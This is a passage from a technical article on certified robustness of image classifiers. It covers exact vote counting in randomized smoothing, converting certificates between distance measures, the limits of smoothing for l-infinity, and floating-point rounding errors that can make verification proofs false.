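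This requires severe noise. At λ = 6, eleven in twelve thresholds are above 1, so a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture contains information about only 256 of its 3,072 features on average. For those features, it shows only which side of a threshold each one was on.

### Counting the votes exactly

Other smoothing methods estimate the votes by sampling. They typically classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and the resulting certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. Levine and Feizi's method counts the votes exactly, which it can do because images are stored in 8 bits.

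The proof adds up probabilities, which is valid even if the thresholds depend on one another. Levine and Feizi therefore derive all 3,072 thresholds from one random number. Each feature's threshold is this shared number plus a fixed offset, modulo 2λ. On the 8-bit grid, thresholds only need to lie halfway between levels. With λ = 6, the shared number then has 12 × 255 = 3,060 possible values, and the classifier can run once for each. Independent thresholds would require 3,060 to the power of 3,072 runs.

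The offsets matter because without them all the thresholds would be equal, and eleven copies in twelve would be plain grey.

This shortcut doesn't work with ordinary additive noise. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two features, in which the same random number is added to both. A classifier that outputs yes only when the first feature exceeds the second by more than 0.4 will always output yes for (0.8, 0.2) and no for (0.6, 0.4), because the noise doesn't change the difference between the features. The share of yes votes falls from 100% to 0% over a Manhattan distance of 0.4, whereas a valid certificate at that noise level would allow a change of only 40 percentage points.

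Limited precision was the original reason for preferring l-infinity, and it also makes an exact Manhattan certificate practical. The certificate covers only the 8-bit images in the ball, but an attacker who has to supply an 8-bit file can't use any others.

These are the best CIFAR-10 results that Levine and Feizi report at each radius, next to their reproduction of the previous best method, which adds uniform noise:

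| Manhattan radius | Certified, uniform noise | Certified, splitting noise | Unperturbed images, splitting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 63.1% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 51.3% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 42.7% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 36.5% | 55.0% |

At the highest noise level, exact counting took 0.41 seconds to certify one picture, while sampling took 13.44 seconds. Levine and Feizi also tested 500 ImageNet pictures at three noise levels. Splitting noise certified more pictures than uniform noise in every setting, but exact counting made less difference than on CIFAR-10.

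The radii are still far below the Manhattan budget of 12 that attackers usually get. A certified radius can't exceed λ, so a radius of 12 would need a λ of at least 12. Each noisy copy would then contain information about, on average, at most 128 features.

*Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) derives larger certified Manhattan radii for existing classifiers by using the fact that every feature of a valid image lies between 0 and 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims much stronger certificates, with certified accuracies of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. Robustness at that level is plausible, since Croce and Hein measured about 71% under attack at a budget of 8. But the method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation to the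 network, and a bound on the approximation doesn't necessarily hold for the network itself. These figures shouldn't be treated as equivalent to an exact count until someone has checked that step.

### Translating certificates into l-infinity

A certificate for one distance always implies one for another, but usually a much weaker one. To get an l-infinity radius, one reverses the rule that Huang and colleagues used for attack budgets, dividing a Manhattan radius by the number of features d and an l2 radius by √d, which is about 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 picture:

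| Certified radius | l-infinity radius, 3,072 features | l-infinity radius, 150,528 features |
|---|---|---|
| l1, 4 | 0.33 of a level | 0.007 of a level |
| l2, 108/255 | 1.95 levels | 0.28 of a level |
| l2, 1 | 4.6 levels | 0.66 of a level |

The largest Manhattan certificate in Levine and Feizi's table, 4, guarantees an l-infinity radius so small that rounding would erase any change within it. Conversion in the other direction is just as poor, since an l-infinity certificate of 8 levels guarantees a Manhattan radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03.

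The l2 certificates translate better to l-infinity. *Enhancing Certified Robustness* introduces BRONet-L, which has a certified accuracy of 57.2% at an l2 radius of 72/255. That radius covers a one-level change to every feature, whose l2 size is about 55/255. At 108/255, or just under two levels, the certified accuracy is 42.5%. Under an l-infinity attack with a budget of two levels, the same network kept an accuracy of 68.8%, which is higher than the STAPS network's. BRONet-L may therefore be more robust than the STAPS network at that budget, although its certificate proves much less about l-infinity.

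*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) gives 78.1% as the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141 (36/255). BRONet-L reaches 70.6% at the same radius. The largest l-infinity ball that fits within this radius allows each value to change by only 0.65 of a level, so the result doesn't cover a one-level change to the whole picture.

### Why smoothing struggles with l-infinity

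The most common kind of smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the leading label, the certified l2 radius is

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is about 1.16, whatever the size of the picture. Dividing by √d gives an l-infinity radius that shrinks as the number of features grows. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) lists the best results then known for this approach on CIFAR-10 as 62.6% at 2 levels and 25.2% at 8 levels.

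Two papers from 2020 largely rule out avoiding this problem with a different kind of noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise that gives an l-infinity certificate for every base classifier must have a typical size per feature that grows in proportion to ε√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that no other noise gives certificates that scale substantially better with d than those from Gaussian noise.

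The square root arises because random changes partly cancel, unlike an attacker's. Raising every feature by ε adds εd to their total, while independent noise of size τ moves it by about τ√d. A base classifier that uses the total can therefore detect the attack unless τ is at least comparable to ε√d. Leaving constant factors aside, a budget of 8 levels requires noise of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12 on a 224-by-224-pixel image, on the 0-to-1 scale.

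*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that larger pictures can tolerate more noise, which weakens the result somewhat. If a large picture repeats each pixel of a small one in a 7-by-7 block, averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of 7. This exactly offsets the extra noise that the larger picture needs, so the extra pixels neither help nor harm.

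The same survey describes a method that also uses the votes under a second kind of noise and can certify l2 radii that grow with √d, which would cancel the factor of √d lost in converting an l2 radius to an l-infinity radius. This doesn't contradict Blum and colleagues' theorem, because the second set of votes provides extra information about the base classifier. The theorem doesn't apply to interval and Lipschitz methods either, since they use the network's weights.

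### Proofs for real numbers, programs with rounding errors

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every calculation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the difference can make a proof false. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to certify them for l-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 2/255. Their attack had three steps:

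1. Dim a certified image until the verifier can only just prove it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the cube where the correct label's lead is smallest.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 around that point until the running network gets the label wrong.

They tried this on 32 images from each data set, using five standard ways of computing the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example inside a cube that the verifier had certified as safe. The success rate ranged from 1 in 32 images to 25 in 32, depending on the data set and the method of computation.

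The changes in the final step are about 20,000 times smaller than one level, and the dimming has to be precise to about one part in ten million. A system that accepts only 8-bit files would block this attack because it couldn't receive either image. The proof would still be unsound, because an 8-bit image could happen to lie just as close to the boundary.

Jia and Rinard warn that certifying a slightly larger ball than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because a network can magnify small errors. They suggest putting the network's internal calculations on a grid too. If the grid's steps are larger than any possible rounding error, the computer can round the errors away.

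Floating-point rounding can make the certificates from randomized smoothing false, as *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) demonstrated with a one-line classifier. When a computer adds noise to a feature, it rounds the sum, and the last digits of the result retain a trace of the original value. The classifier subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result is unchanged. Every noisy copy of 210/255 passed this test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. Standard smoothing therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although 0 is 0.82 away and the smoothed classifier gives it the other label.

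The trick also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier with a certified l2 radius of about 3.8 around a chosen CIFAR-10 image. Raising 512 random features by one level, an l2 distance of less than 0.09, cut the vote for the image's label from nearly 100% to 20% or less. They worry that a company could use such a classifier to fake certificates on a test set it had seen in advance.

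Their remedy relies on the 8-bit grid. The program draws each noisy feature directly from the whole-number levels, including some below 0 and above 255, instead of adding noise to a stored image. The probabilities match those that rounding exact Gaussian noise would give, and the program calculates them with exact arithmetic. The noisy copies then contain no stray digits that could reveal the original. For the one-line classifier, the certified radius falls to the correct value, 0.6.

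The repair barely changed the results on the ordinary networks tested. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 fell from 60.2% to 60.0%. The time per CIFAR-10 image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds, provided the program reused the same noise for every image.

Rounding errors inside the network matter less for these grid-based certificates. The theorems of Levine and Feizi and of Voráček and Hein hold for any base classifier, so the base classifier can be the program as it runs, rounding errors included. For Levine and Feizi's exact count, the program must always give the same output for the same input. A different graphics processor may round differently, which in effect makes the program a different classifier that needs its own certificate.

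Work on Lipschitz methods continues. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies certificates for networks run in floating-point arithmetic, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier* provides a certifying program that is itself proved correct. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, the verified program came within 0.3 percentage points of the best unverified result, 95.7%. On CIFAR-10, the network it certified classified only 57.7% of unperturbed images correctly, about 30 points below the most advanced networks of its kind.
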